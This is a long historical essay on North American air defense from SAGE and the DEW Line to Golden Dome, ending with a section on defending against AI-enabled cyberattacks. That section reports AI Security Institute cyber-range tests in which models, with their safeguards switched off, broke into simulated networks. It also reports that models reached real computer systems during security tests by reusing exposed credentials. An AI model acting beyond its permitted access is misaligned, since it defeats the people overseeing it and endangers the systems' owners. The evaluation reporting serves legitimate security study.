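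Canada's later purchases also suggest that cost mattered more than the government admitted. Canada accepted two squadrons of BOMARC missiles and, in 1961, 66 American F-101B fighters, all of them weapons against bombers. It evidently still wanted a bomber defense, but one that cost less than the Arrow.

### The cancellation of March 1960

Air Defense Command fought for all ten Super Combat Centers and at first had the Air Force's support. In December 1959 the Defense Department stopped all purchases of equipment for them pending a study. The study, finished around 1 February 1960, recommended leaving all of SAGE unhardened because of the cost. The command replied that the hardened system would be cheaper, although in its own plan it had estimated that system would cost $272 million more. It conceded that the unhardened system could be complete by early 1964 and the hardened one only by mid-1965.

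Schaffel gives a better reason for the cancellation. A presidential committee concluded in February that engineers might be able to make the centers strong enough, but their communications would remain vulnerable to blast and to electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion that can ruin electronics. Planners had intended to place communications equipment at least 22 km from each center, but the radars and telephone lines would still have been exposed. A commander 150 m underground could have done little without radar data or a way to reach the fighters.

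Meanwhile, the hearings in Congress were going badly. In January Representative George Mahon of Texas, once a champion of air defense, pointed out that the country had spent $30 billion on it in ten years and had plans to raise the total to $50 billion. He asked whether the country needed both BOMARC and Nike. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the program as a good balance but admitted that General Kuter at NORAD wanted more. The Pentagon's research director called progress on the longer-range BOMARC "encouraging", although its first five test launches had all failed.

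In mid-February Major General Howell Estes began a review for the Air Force with about 100 technicians. He didn't ask Air Defense Command for its detailed ideas because, as he later told Congress, he already knew they "would not coincide with ours". On 24 March General White presented the results. The Air Force wanted BOMARC at only ten sites, which cut that year's request from $421 million to $40 million. It also wanted to drop the Super Combat Centers, which would save another $132 million. White said he was certain that air defense "could absorb the national budget" and still not guarantee complete protection. On 30 March the Air Force formally told NORAD it was canceling the centers because of "severe resource limitations" and more urgent military needs.

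In 1963, Canada finished the only underground center that survived the cancellation. It had to use the old vacuum-tube computer because the transistor model was no longer available.

The Super Combat Centers could not have opened until 1965, when they would have faced a much larger Soviet missile force than the one that prompted them. They would have made SAGE much harder to attack for a few years, but their weak communications were a good reason for the government not to fund them.

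### Cheyenne Mountain

The Air Force did put one headquarters underground. In the early 1950s Air Defense Command directed the whole country's air defense from an office building in Colorado Springs, partly from a former latrine. In 1954 it moved to a concrete-block building. General Partridge told the Joint Chiefs in July 1958 that the new center was so flimsy, and so close to the street, that "a man with a bazooka passing in a car" could put it out of action.

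Partridge had asked for an underground center in December 1956. The Joint Chiefs approved one in principle in February 1959, and RAND recommended Cheyenne Mountain, just outside the city. Workers finished excavating in May 1964 and completed the center's eleven buildings in December 1965. The buildings stood on steel springs beneath about 450 m of granite. The center had its own power, water and food, so it could operate for 30 days after its crew sealed it.

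Schaffel writes that the center could survive a 30-megaton explosion at the distance where the overpressure on the surface reached 600 psi. By the formula above, that distance is about 1.75 km, so the figure does not show that the center could survive a direct hit. Like the Super Combat Centers, it would also have depended on outside communications. But it was a single site, and its work did not depend on bombers. Missiles strengthened the case for building it, though they had weakened the case for the Super Combat Centers. In August 1960, before digging started, planners gave it the further task of directing operations against an attack from space.

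### Backup Interceptor Control

SAGE still needed some protection, and the Air Force returned to roughly the idea Lynn had preferred in May 1958. Under Backup Interceptor Control (BUIC), selected radar stations would direct fighters themselves if SAGE was destroyed. These stations had their own radars, so they could keep working if an attack cut the lines to the rest of the network. Keesler Technical Training Center describes BUIC as a cheaper alternative to the Super Combat Centers.

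Planning a backup for SAGE took nearly two years, mainly because the commands disagreed about its size. In 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked Congress for money to let radar stations outside the likely target areas control fighters by hand. In May his research staff recommended keeping SAGE only for use before the battle began, and in June his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, ordered the Air Force to go ahead with a backup. NORAD then proposed 70 stations with small computers, while Air Defense Command wanted 29. They settled on 34. When the last SAGE direction center opened in December 1961, the Air Force already had plans to keep fighting if it lost all the centers.

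The planners chose sites at least 15 miles (24 km) from expected targets. This was about twice the distance at which a 5-megaton air burst would destroy a SAGE blockhouse, so a missile aimed at a SAC base would probably not have destroyed the stations. But the stations had no special hardening, and an attacker with enough missiles could aim at each one. Canada suggested cutting the number of stations to 22, one for each sector, to reduce running costs, but admitted this would make each one a more attractive target.

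McNamara's department approved BUIC in March 1962, in two phases. In the first, crews worked by hand, much as they had in 1950. All the stations reached at least a basic level of readiness by 1 December 1962, about a month after the Cuban missile crisis. Canada had agreed only in principle, so the network stopped at the border and covered much less than the Air Force had planned. In the second phase, each station was to have a computer that could follow 40 aircraft and direct ten interceptions at once. This capacity was close to what Whirlwind had achieved on Cape Cod in 1953, but the new computer was small enough for a radar station. By March 1968 Keesler was teaching crews to use a third version.

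The money for BUIC came largely from other parts of the air defense system. In November 1961 the Air Force reduced its remaining order for frequency-changing search radars from 17 to 12 and for new height-finders from 50 to 24. It also planned to modify 86 gap-fillers instead of 136. It hoped these and other cuts would free about $100 million. BUIC improved the chance that someone could direct the fighters after a missile attack, but the cuts would leave the radars easier to jam.

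### McNamara and the closures

McNamara expected Soviet missiles to arrive before the bombers, so he considered large parts of the warning and control network "either obsolete or of marginal value" (quoted in Wainstein et al.). The missiles could also destroy the air defenses before the bombers came. He doubted that anyone could build an effective missile defense, and without one he saw little point in an expensive defense against bombers. He came to rely on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would attack if the other could always destroy it in return.

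Wainstein and colleagues describe the DEW Line radars that stayed open after 1963 as a "tactical holdback line". If Soviet bombers had to stay north of that line until BMEWS detected the missiles, the bombers would reach their targets three or four hours after the missiles.

The Mid-Canada Line, which could not locate an aircraft, had no comparable use. Canada closed the western part in January 1964 and the rest in April 1965. The line was fully operational for six to seven years, so its construction cost more than C$30 million per year of use. The Navy ended its ocean barriers in 1965. The Air Force began closing SAGE direction centers in 1963 and had six left in the United States at the end of 1969.

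The Air Force protested because the Soviet bomber force was not shrinking. Kuter had warned that the Soviets might send some or all of it against hardened American missile sites after a first missile strike. This argument was serious in 1960 because, by the calculation above, destroying a 200 psi target would have taken about 70 early Soviet missiles, while a bomber crew could aim far more accurately. Its weakness was that the bombers would arrive hours after the first strike, and the United States could have launched its missiles by then.

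The Air Force wanted better equipment before it gave up the old. From 1962 it studied an airborne radar that could detect low-flying aircraft over land and would be harder to destroy than a building. Air Defense Command also pressed for an improved fighter until 1966. The Air Force asked McNamara for more money, but Schaffel found that it was unwilling to give up anything else to pay for air defense, as it had already shown by choosing the B-70 bomber over the F-108 fighter.

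The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept improving its bomber defenses. By 1956 it had about 550,000 people in air defense, compared with about 130,000 in the United States. McNamara called the continued buildup "fanaticism" and attributed it to an emotional need to defend Mother Russia. The Soviet Union also had much more to gain from stopping bombers than the United States did, because American bombers could carry far more nuclear weapons than Soviet ones.

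McNamara had a strong case against the largest and most expensive parts of the system, which could not prevent a catastrophe once missiles were falling. His case did not justify removing everything, because a thin line of radars and a few fighters were enough to make a surprise attack by bombers alone risky.

Some officials in the early 1960s also expected warning to matter less as SAC's bombers gave way to missiles that could survive a first strike. The change came more slowly than they expected. In 1968 bombers still made up 945 of the 2,650 main American strategic weapons carriers, or 36 percent, and they could survive only by taking off in time. Warning also gave the president a few minutes to decide how to respond.

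| Element | Value after the ICBM | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE direction centers | Lost most of it | They could direct fighters only until missiles destroyed them, and one missile could destroy a center |
| BOMARC | Lost most of it | It could not stop missiles, and its fixed launch sites were exposed to them |
| Mid-Canada Line | Lost all of it | It could not locate aircraft, and other lines gave earlier warning or better tracks |
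| Ocean barriers and Texas Towers | Lost most of it | They were expensive to run and watched only for aircraft |
| DEW Line search radars | Kept some | They prevented a surprise attack by bombers alone and held bombers back in a mixed attack |
| Fighters | Kept some | They could leave their bases on warning and intercept bombers that followed the missiles |
| BUIC | Gained value | It could direct fighters after the loss of SAGE, at least until the attacker had missiles to spare for it |
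| Cheyenne Mountain | Gained value | It handled warning of missiles and attacks from space as well as bombers |
| BMEWS | Gained value | SAC's bombers and the president depended on its fifteen minutes of warning |

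## Later use, cost and historians' verdicts, 1969 to 2026

After McNamara's closures, North America's air defenses kept shrinking for more than a decade. On 5 October 1969 a defecting Cuban pilot flew an armed MiG-17 fighter undetected from Havana to Homestead Air Force Base in Florida. Two years later a plane carrying Cuban officials to a sugar cane conference went unnoticed until its pilot asked the New Orleans airport for landing instructions. Congress investigated and found the border from Florida to California practically defenseless. In 1972 the Defense Department set up ten radar sites along it.

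Schaffel counts more than 100 fighter squadrons under NORAD in December 1961 and only 15 two decades later, still flying aircraft designed in the 1950s. The Soviet bomber force had stayed at about 200 aircraft. A 1972 treaty restricted missile defenses, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate in 1974 that without missile defenses, a defense against bombers was "of little practical value". By then the Air Force described its air defenses as a means of surveillance and warning.

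The last SAGE computers ran until 1983, 25 years after the first sector opened, though IBM dates the system's retirement to January 1984. The centers that replaced them used radars the Air Force shared with civil aviation authorities.

### Cruise missiles and the North Warning System

A cruise missile is a pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead to its target. Early models were large and inaccurate. By about 1980, small jet engines and guidance that compared the ground below with a stored map let a missile roughly 6 m long fly about 2,500 km at a height of 100 m or less. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to put such missiles on a new version of the Tu-95, a propeller-driven heavy bomber from the 1950s.

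Low flight had always been the radar lines' main weakness, and cruise missiles made it much worse. By the radar horizon formula, an antenna 30 m high can detect a missile flying at 50 m only within 52 km, a distance the missile covers in less than four minutes at 800 km/h. The missile is also small. If it reflects a hundredth as much energy as a bomber, a radar can detect it at slightly less than a third of the range, because echoes fade with the fourth power of distance. One bomber could release between six and sixteen of these missiles.

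The bomber no longer had to come near its target either. Seattle is about 2,400 km from the 69th parallel, so a crew could have launched missiles at it from over the DEW Line. To hit New York, it would have had to fly about 600 km farther south or approach over the Atlantic. The defenders' best chance was to shoot down the bomber before it released its missiles, which meant detecting it far to the north and having fighters within reach.

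The DEW Line was badly suited to this because it had lacked a low-altitude fence since 1963. In March 1985 President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Brian Mulroney agreed to replace it with the North Warning System, which officially took over on 15 July 1993. The new line runs about 4,800 km from Alaska to southern Labrador. Counts vary from 13 to 15 long-range radars and from 36 to 39 short-range ones, partly because some sites have closed. The short-range radars fill low-altitude gaps and have no resident crews. Several stand at or near intermediate stations that the Air Force abandoned in 1963, such as Stokes Point in the Yukon, which reopened in 1991.

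Detecting cruise missiles is easier than stopping them. The Arms Control Association's *CBO Projects Skyrocketing Missile Defense Costs* describes a 2021 study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress. The CBO doubted that a nationwide defense against cruise missiles was feasible and that an enemy would choose them for a large attack. The second doubt is reasonable, since a cruise missile takes about three hours to fly 2,500 km, far longer than an ICBM's whole flight.

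### Cleaning up the Canadian stations

The DEW Line left fuel drums, landfills and contaminated soil across the Canadian Arctic. Of the 42 stations on Canadian territory, 21 closed in the early 1960s and passed to the department for northern affairs (Government of Canada, 2009). The Department of National Defence kept the other 21 and began to investigate their condition in 1989. It found oil and fuel in the soil, and some sites also had solvents, lead, mercury and PCBs, oily chemicals once common in electrical equipment. PCBs break down very slowly and build up in animal fat, so they were a particular danger to people who lived by hunting and fishing.

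Clean-up began at two sites in 1996. Unlike the original builders, the department first negotiated with the people who lived there. An agreement with the Inuvialuit in 1996 covered six stations, and one with the Inuit of Nunavut in 1998 covered fifteen. Workers demolished buildings, stabilized old landfills, built new ones and shipped the most contaminated soil south. Radio Canada International's *Cleanup complete on radar site in Nunavut, Canada* (2013) reports that the work at Cape Dyer alone, led by an Inuit-owned company, took nine years.

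Department of National Defence (2014) announced in March 2014 that the clean-up of its 21 sites was complete, at a cost of C$575 million. It was the largest environmental clean-up the Canadian government had ever undertaken, and monitoring was to continue for 25 years. The average of C$27 million per station is roughly a third to a half of the inflation-adjusted cost of building one. Despite the cost, an official in Government of Canada's *The Distant Early Warning Line* describes the contamination as "not severe" and mainly a risk within about 10 km of each site, though a long-term one for wildlife and human health.

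### Canada's over-the-horizon radar

The North Warning System is now old, and later Russian cruise missiles have enough range for bombers to release them well north of it. According to Fergusson (2026), NORAD's commanders recognized the need to modernize as early as 2011, but the Canadian and U.S. governments made it a priority only in 2017. Canada committed money in June 2022. The Department of National Defence's *National Defence announces progress on the Arctic Over-the-Horizon Radar project* (2025) puts the modernization plan at C$38.6 billion over two decades.

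The largest new sensor in the plan is a radar that sends shortwave signals up to the ionosphere, which bends them back to the ground far beyond the horizon. Echoes return the same way. From a layer 300 km up, the horizon is about 1,950 km away, so the beam can in principle come down as far as 3,900 km from the transmitter, though about 3,000 km is more realistic. The first sites are in southern Ontario, about 2,700 km from the 69th parallel. Because the beam arrives from above, a missile cannot avoid detection by flying low. The radar locates aircraft only roughly, which is accurate enough for warning but not for guiding a weapon. The northern lights also disturb the ionosphere, as operators of the DEW Line's long-distance radios discovered.

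Canada is buying the radar from Australia, which has used the technology for decades. The Department of National Defence's *Canada–Australia Partnership on Arctic Over-the-Horizon Radar* (2026) puts the price of the radar itself at C$2.5 billion and the whole program, including land, buildings and installation, at more than C$6 billion. The governments signed the agreement on 22 June 2026 and expect an initial capability by December 2029. The Canadian Press's *Canada, Australia formalize deal for Arctic over-the-horizon radar system* (2026) reports that the system will not be fully operational until 2043, and that landowners near the Ontario sites have petitioned against them. The Government of Canada's *Canada advances Arctic defence on Over-the-Horizon Radar capability through partnership with Australia* (2026) calls the project the first major NORAD capability that Canada has led.

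The three and a half years from the signing in Canberra to first operation almost exactly match the time from Eisenhower's approval of the DEW Line to its handover. But the signing came fifteen years after the first calls for modernization, while Eisenhower approved the DEW Line about a year and a half after the Summer Study proposed it.

Warning systems are again arriving before the means to intercept what they detect. The plan pays for some air weapons, but the Government of Canada's *Annex C* lists defense against advanced cruise missiles and hypersonic missiles among its research priorities. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver.

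### Golden Dome

The United States has returned to missile defense, a problem that the planners of the 1950s could not solve. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a national system, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors on the ground and in orbit. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he first put the price at $175 billion and expected the system to be "fully operational" before his term ends in January 2029.

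The schedule has since moved. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035. General Michael Guetlein, the program's director, puts the cost at $185 billion. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion outside the regular annual budget. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion more by the same route and only $398 million through the regular budget. Senate appropriators objected that this threatened a long-term program, proposed $9.4 billion in regular funding and demanded an independent cost estimate. Guetlein had warned in August that the dispute put the program at risk, but his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that she was not concerned because the money already provided was under contract.

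The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would broadly do what Trump's order describes. The gap does not prove Guetlein's figure wrong, because the CBO priced its own illustrative design and included two decades of operation. But operation explains little of the gap, since buying the equipment accounts for just over $1 trillion, about 70 percent of which the CBO attributes to interceptors in space.

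Space-based interceptors are expensive because most of them are out of reach when a missile takes off. Each one circles the Earth in low orbit in about an hour and a half, while a missile burns its engines for only a few minutes. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors in space and could engage only ten targets at once. That is 780 interceptors, or about $70 billion, for each target. If the Soviet Union had launched all 36 of its ICBMs together at the end of 1962, this layer would have left 26 of them to ground-based interceptors.

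### What SAGE gave computing

The best-documented effects of SAGE are on IBM and on the supply of programmers. IBM reports that the project brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, when the company still earned most of its money from punched-card machines. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, wrote that the company used what it had learned to "skip a grade" in computer development. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), an undergraduate thesis on how MIT sold the system to the Air Force, repeats an estimate that one in eight of the world's programmers was working on SAGE in the mid-1950s. Many of them later moved to other employers.

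Core memory first proved reliable in the Whirlwind computer. IBM learned to manufacture it in quantity for SAGE, and it remained the standard computer memory until the early 1970s. But An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at RCA were working on magnetic memories at about the same time, so computers would probably have had core memory within a few years even without Whirlwind or SAGE.

SAGE's clearest civilian descendant is Sabre, the airline reservation system that IBM built for American Airlines and that went into service in the early 1960s. Agents in many cities used telephone lines to read and change one central record within seconds, much as SAGE's operators shared one picture of the sky. Sabre's original name, Semi-Automatic Business Environment Research, echoed SAGE's. Airlines already had a pressing need to keep track of seats and were using simpler machines to do it. SAGE gave IBM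 a tested way to meet that need.

SAGE's connection with air traffic control is looser. Air defense and air traffic control both involve combining data from many radars into tracks and comparing the tracks with flight plans, and MITRE went on to work on both. The government studied whether SAGE centers could direct civil traffic, but in the 1960s it chose to build a separate system. The tasks are similar enough that engineers would have arrived at similar designs even without drawing on SAGE.

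Some claims about SAGE's influence go well beyond this. IBM includes Fortran, its 1957 programming language, among the products for which SAGE was a platform, but SAGE's programmers wrote in machine language, and IBM developed Fortran mainly for scientists and engineers. Rozee writes that SAGE "created digital computers as we know them today", but Remington Rand was selling its UNIVAC to businesses before IBM won the SAGE contract, and Whirlwind had begun with Navy money for another purpose. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that SAGE brought interactive, networked computing into use several years early and helped IBM to dominate the industry.

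### The $30 billion

Congressman Mahon's figure of $30 billion for air defense in the 1950s covers far more than SAGE and the DEW Line. The DEW Line cost about $500 million to build. The official estimate for SAGE was $2.2 billion, which included some spending after 1960. Together the two figures equal about 9 percent of Mahon's, and most of the rest went to fighters, missiles, other radars, bases and crews.

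The $30 billion was about 7 percent of U.S. national defense spending in that decade and 0.7 percent of the country's economic output. Schaffel finds that in the early 1960s the strategic offensive forces received about four times as much as air defense. In 2026 prices, $30 billion would be roughly $370 billion, or $37 billion a year for ten years. The CBO's design for Golden Dome would average $60 billion a year, but that is only about 0.2 percent of output because the economy is now much larger.

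The verdict is much harsher when the cost is compared with the threat that actually appeared. The Soviet Union had 121 heavy bombers at the end of 1960, so the United States had spent about $250 million on defenses for each one, when a new B-52 cost roughly $8 million. This comparison is unfair because it leaves out the hundreds of Tu-4s that could have flown one-way missions, and because American planners did not know the actual number and expected 700 to 800 heavy bombers. But even on their forecast, the defenses cost about $40 million per bomber, so an attacker could have added bombers for far less than the defenders would have spent to counter them.

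The money was meant to prevent the destruction of cities, so it is fairer to compare it with the damage a bomber could do than with the bomber's price. If a nuclear attack would have cost the United States one year's output, about $500 billion in 1959, then even ignoring the deaths, spending $30 billion on air defenses would have been worthwhile if it made an attack during the decade less likely by six percentage points, or reduced the expected damage by the same amount. The DEW Line cost less than $1 billion to build and run through 1960, so it needed to lower the chance by only 0.2 percentage points. Counting the deaths would lower both thresholds a good deal. Nobody can measure how much the defenses or the DEW Line reduced the risk, but it is easy to believe that the line met its threshold, because it made SAC's bombers hard to catch on the ground. It is much harder to believe that defenses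 which might have intercepted a quarter of the attackers reduced the risk by six points.

The comparison should also include what else the money could have bought. In 1952 RAND proposed more bases, shelters and alert aircraft for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), and those would have kept much of their value after missiles became the main threat.

### Historians' verdicts

Rozee gives the bluntest judgment of SAGE, that "it never worked". She argues that enemy bombers could easily have jammed its radars and that missiles had made it obsolete by the time it was complete. She is wrong about the machinery, since the computers were rarely down and SAGE tracked aircraft almost perfectly in the Deep River tests when nobody jammed it. But her judgment is close to the truth for a large Soviet attack, because chaff and jamming did defeat the system in exercises. Calling the jamming "trivial" goes too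 far, because SAC needed hundreds of aircraft and years of practice, and the defenders were improving their radars.

Rozee's more original argument is that the Air Force chose SAGE over the University of Michigan's rival system because of MIT's connections. MIT's president, James Killian, threatened to close its laboratory, and IBM promised Michigan only limited help. She writes that the Air Force had no new facts about either system when it made its choice in May 1953. Michigan had proposed a modest improvement to the existing network, with small analog computers that left control at the radar stations. That system would have coped less well with a mass attack, but the loss of one building would not have blinded a whole sector. The Air Force went back to controlling fighters from radar stations when it adopted BUIC in 1962.

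The historian Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), argues that SAGE mattered more for its political and ideological effects than as a defense. He says it changed how the Air Force understood command and expressed a Cold War belief that computers could monitor and control the whole world as one enclosed system. Some of the record supports him. When the National Security Council discussed continental defense in September 1953, Nixon worried about whether the program would satisfy newspaper columnists. But politics and ideology cannot fully explain the program, because the same officials were also trying to keep SAC from being destroyed on its airfields, and the government cut the system heavily once it was no longer needed for that purpose.

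Schaffel, writing for the Air Force, is kinder and calls the result the most sophisticated air defense system ever built. According to the foreword to his history, the aim was to persuade the Soviets that an attack "might not succeed". That is a lower and more sensible standard than stopping the bombers, and the warning lines came closest to meeting it. SAGE and its weapons added some doubt about how many bombers would arrive. This had some value as a hedge while the Soviet Union had few missiles, but much less than the money spent on them would suggest.

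People who lived beside the radar stations could also judge the DEW Line by how it changed their lives. *Western Electric Turns North*, by Farish and Lackenbauer, quotes a Canadian observer, C. J. Marshall, who wrote in 1957 that the line's military value was open to debate, but that it was undoubtedly a dramatic feat of engineering and that "life in the Canadian Arctic will never be the same again".

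## Defending against AI systems whose methods of attack change, 2025 to 2026

The builders of SAGE and the DEW Line prepared for bombers while the Soviet Union was developing missiles. People who want to protect society from attacks by artificial intelligence (AI) may face a harder version of this problem, because an AI system could improve several times while they are still building defenses, and it could choose its own methods. Writers on AI disagree about whether a society can harden itself against attacks involving AI, partly because some have in mind criminals or terrorists who use AI, while others mean an AI system that pursues its own aims and that nobody controls.

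### The case for preparing

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, considers criminals and terrorists. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed keeping dangerous AI models from them by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models against theft and building safeguards into them. Toner thinks this cannot work for long because any given ability keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

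Nuclear controls have not had this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that these controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments could more or less enforce them because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner would rather use the delay before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It begins when an ability appears in frontier models, the most advanced available, and ends when the ability is widely available. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what is coming. They could help power and water companies rework their security, use the best models to develop defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against engineered diseases, they could stockpile protective equipment and develop medicines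 that work on many viruses. Governments could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of new abilities and forecasting dangerous ones earlier.

Toner does not promise that adaptation will work, and she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She leaves out attacks by AI systems acting on their own, and is less hopeful that adaptation would help against those.

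Others have reached similar conclusions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a necessary complement to limits on what AI systems can do, and defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technology in general, but especially technology that improves the ability to defend more than the ability to do harm. By that standard, a radar is a better investment than a bomber. The distinction is less clear for AI, since a model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders.

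William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry more about time in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI systems that can do research might produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They also think people cannot leave all the resulting problems to later AI systems, because some chances to prepare will have passed by then. The R-7 entered service 6.9 years after Stalin's decree. If the missile had been developed ten times faster, it would have taken about eight months, while the DEW Line would still have taken three and a half years unless its builders had sped up too.

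### An attacker nobody can anticipate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that any such preparation would be enough. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. They argue that nobody can list the methods it would use, just as a person can be confident of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. An Aztec soldier who saw a Spanish ship arrive could not have prepared for guns, because he did not know such weapons were possible. They therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

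The argument is strongest in areas that humans understand poorly, such as biology or the workings of very complicated software. It is weaker where physical limits are well understood. A chess program that starts without its queen can lose to a good human player, and an AI system that needed factories or laboratories would have to spend time acquiring them. The argument also does not establish how large an advantage the attacker needs. A superintelligence might have enough, but the attackers of 2026 were much weaker, and whether defenders can keep up with them matters a good deal.

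### Two simulated networks

The best measurements of the pace of change come from cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One represents a small, weakly defended company, and attacking it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

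AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A security company helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. On 1 December, eight months after the first report, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the scores:

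| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The result is unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded three times in four would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3 percent of the time. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

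The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Zero Energy cannot show how often the models would get past an alert security team, just as Lincoln Laboratory's trials on Cape Cod could not show how SAGE would perform against jamming.

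Still, the result gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support on a small scale. Professionals designed the network and others reviewed it, but the models found routes that nobody had deliberately included. Both groups of professionals missed these routes, even though people could understand them.

AISI has also estimated the rate of improvement. It measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, and then how quickly that time doubles. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months the following February, and that newer models have surpassed the earlier projections. If the doubling time stays constant, the length of task that models can complete while a defense is under construction grows by a factor of

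growth = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a five-month project would end up facing models that could handle tasks about twice as long as when it began. A project that took 42 months, as the DEW Line did, would face models that could handle tasks about 490 times as long, or 38 times at the slower rate. The trend is not a reliable guide over 42 months, since its estimated speed nearly doubled in three months. But even at the slower rate, a defense that takes as long to build as the DEW Line looks hopeless if it is designed against the abilities models have when work begins.

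### How long the buffer lasts

Most attackers do not have a frontier model without safeguards. Many use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them and remove their safeguards. The gap between open-weight and frontier models is a rough measure of Toner's buffer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

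In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps by frontier models. The two organizations used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap changed between July and October. Both estimates are much shorter than the couple of years Toner gave, but she was describing models that run on a gaming computer, and a large open-weight model needs far more hardware.

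The buffer can also be shorter than these figures imply. Criminals buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, and a government may have strong models of its own. But companies can use frontier models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credited AI with helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

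But a fix protects only the people who have installed it, and publishing it can show an attacker where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a web browser whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. An open-weight model used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which depends as much on how companies organize their releases as on how well AI writes code.

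### What attackers did in 2026

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the NCSC's findings of 24 November. Since September the NCSC had seen many more attacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. The agents worked faster and more cheaply than people, searched exhaustively and learned at once from their failures. But they exploited only known weaknesses, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

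Earlier in November, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a network that followed many of the same good practices. The two findings are compatible, because the NCSC was describing attackers who mostly used cheap tools against careless organizations, and AISI was testing the best models available against a careful one. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind, by about the middle of 2027 they might be able to do what the Astra models did, and the NCSC's finding may then be out of date. In its reply to the AISI result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warns that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

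Systems acting outside their limits have also used simple methods so far. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. It is mildly reassuring that defenses against such methods would have stopped them. But it is little evidence of what a more capable system would do, since an attacker has no reason to invent a new method while an old one works.

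Defenders have AI too, but they cannot use it as freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC. An attacking program gets a clear signal of success, because it either gets in or does not, and a failed attempt has little consequence. A defending program gets no such signal, and it acts on systems that people are using. A faulty fix can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which takes time. Chismon considers safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem and advises organizations not to wait for it.

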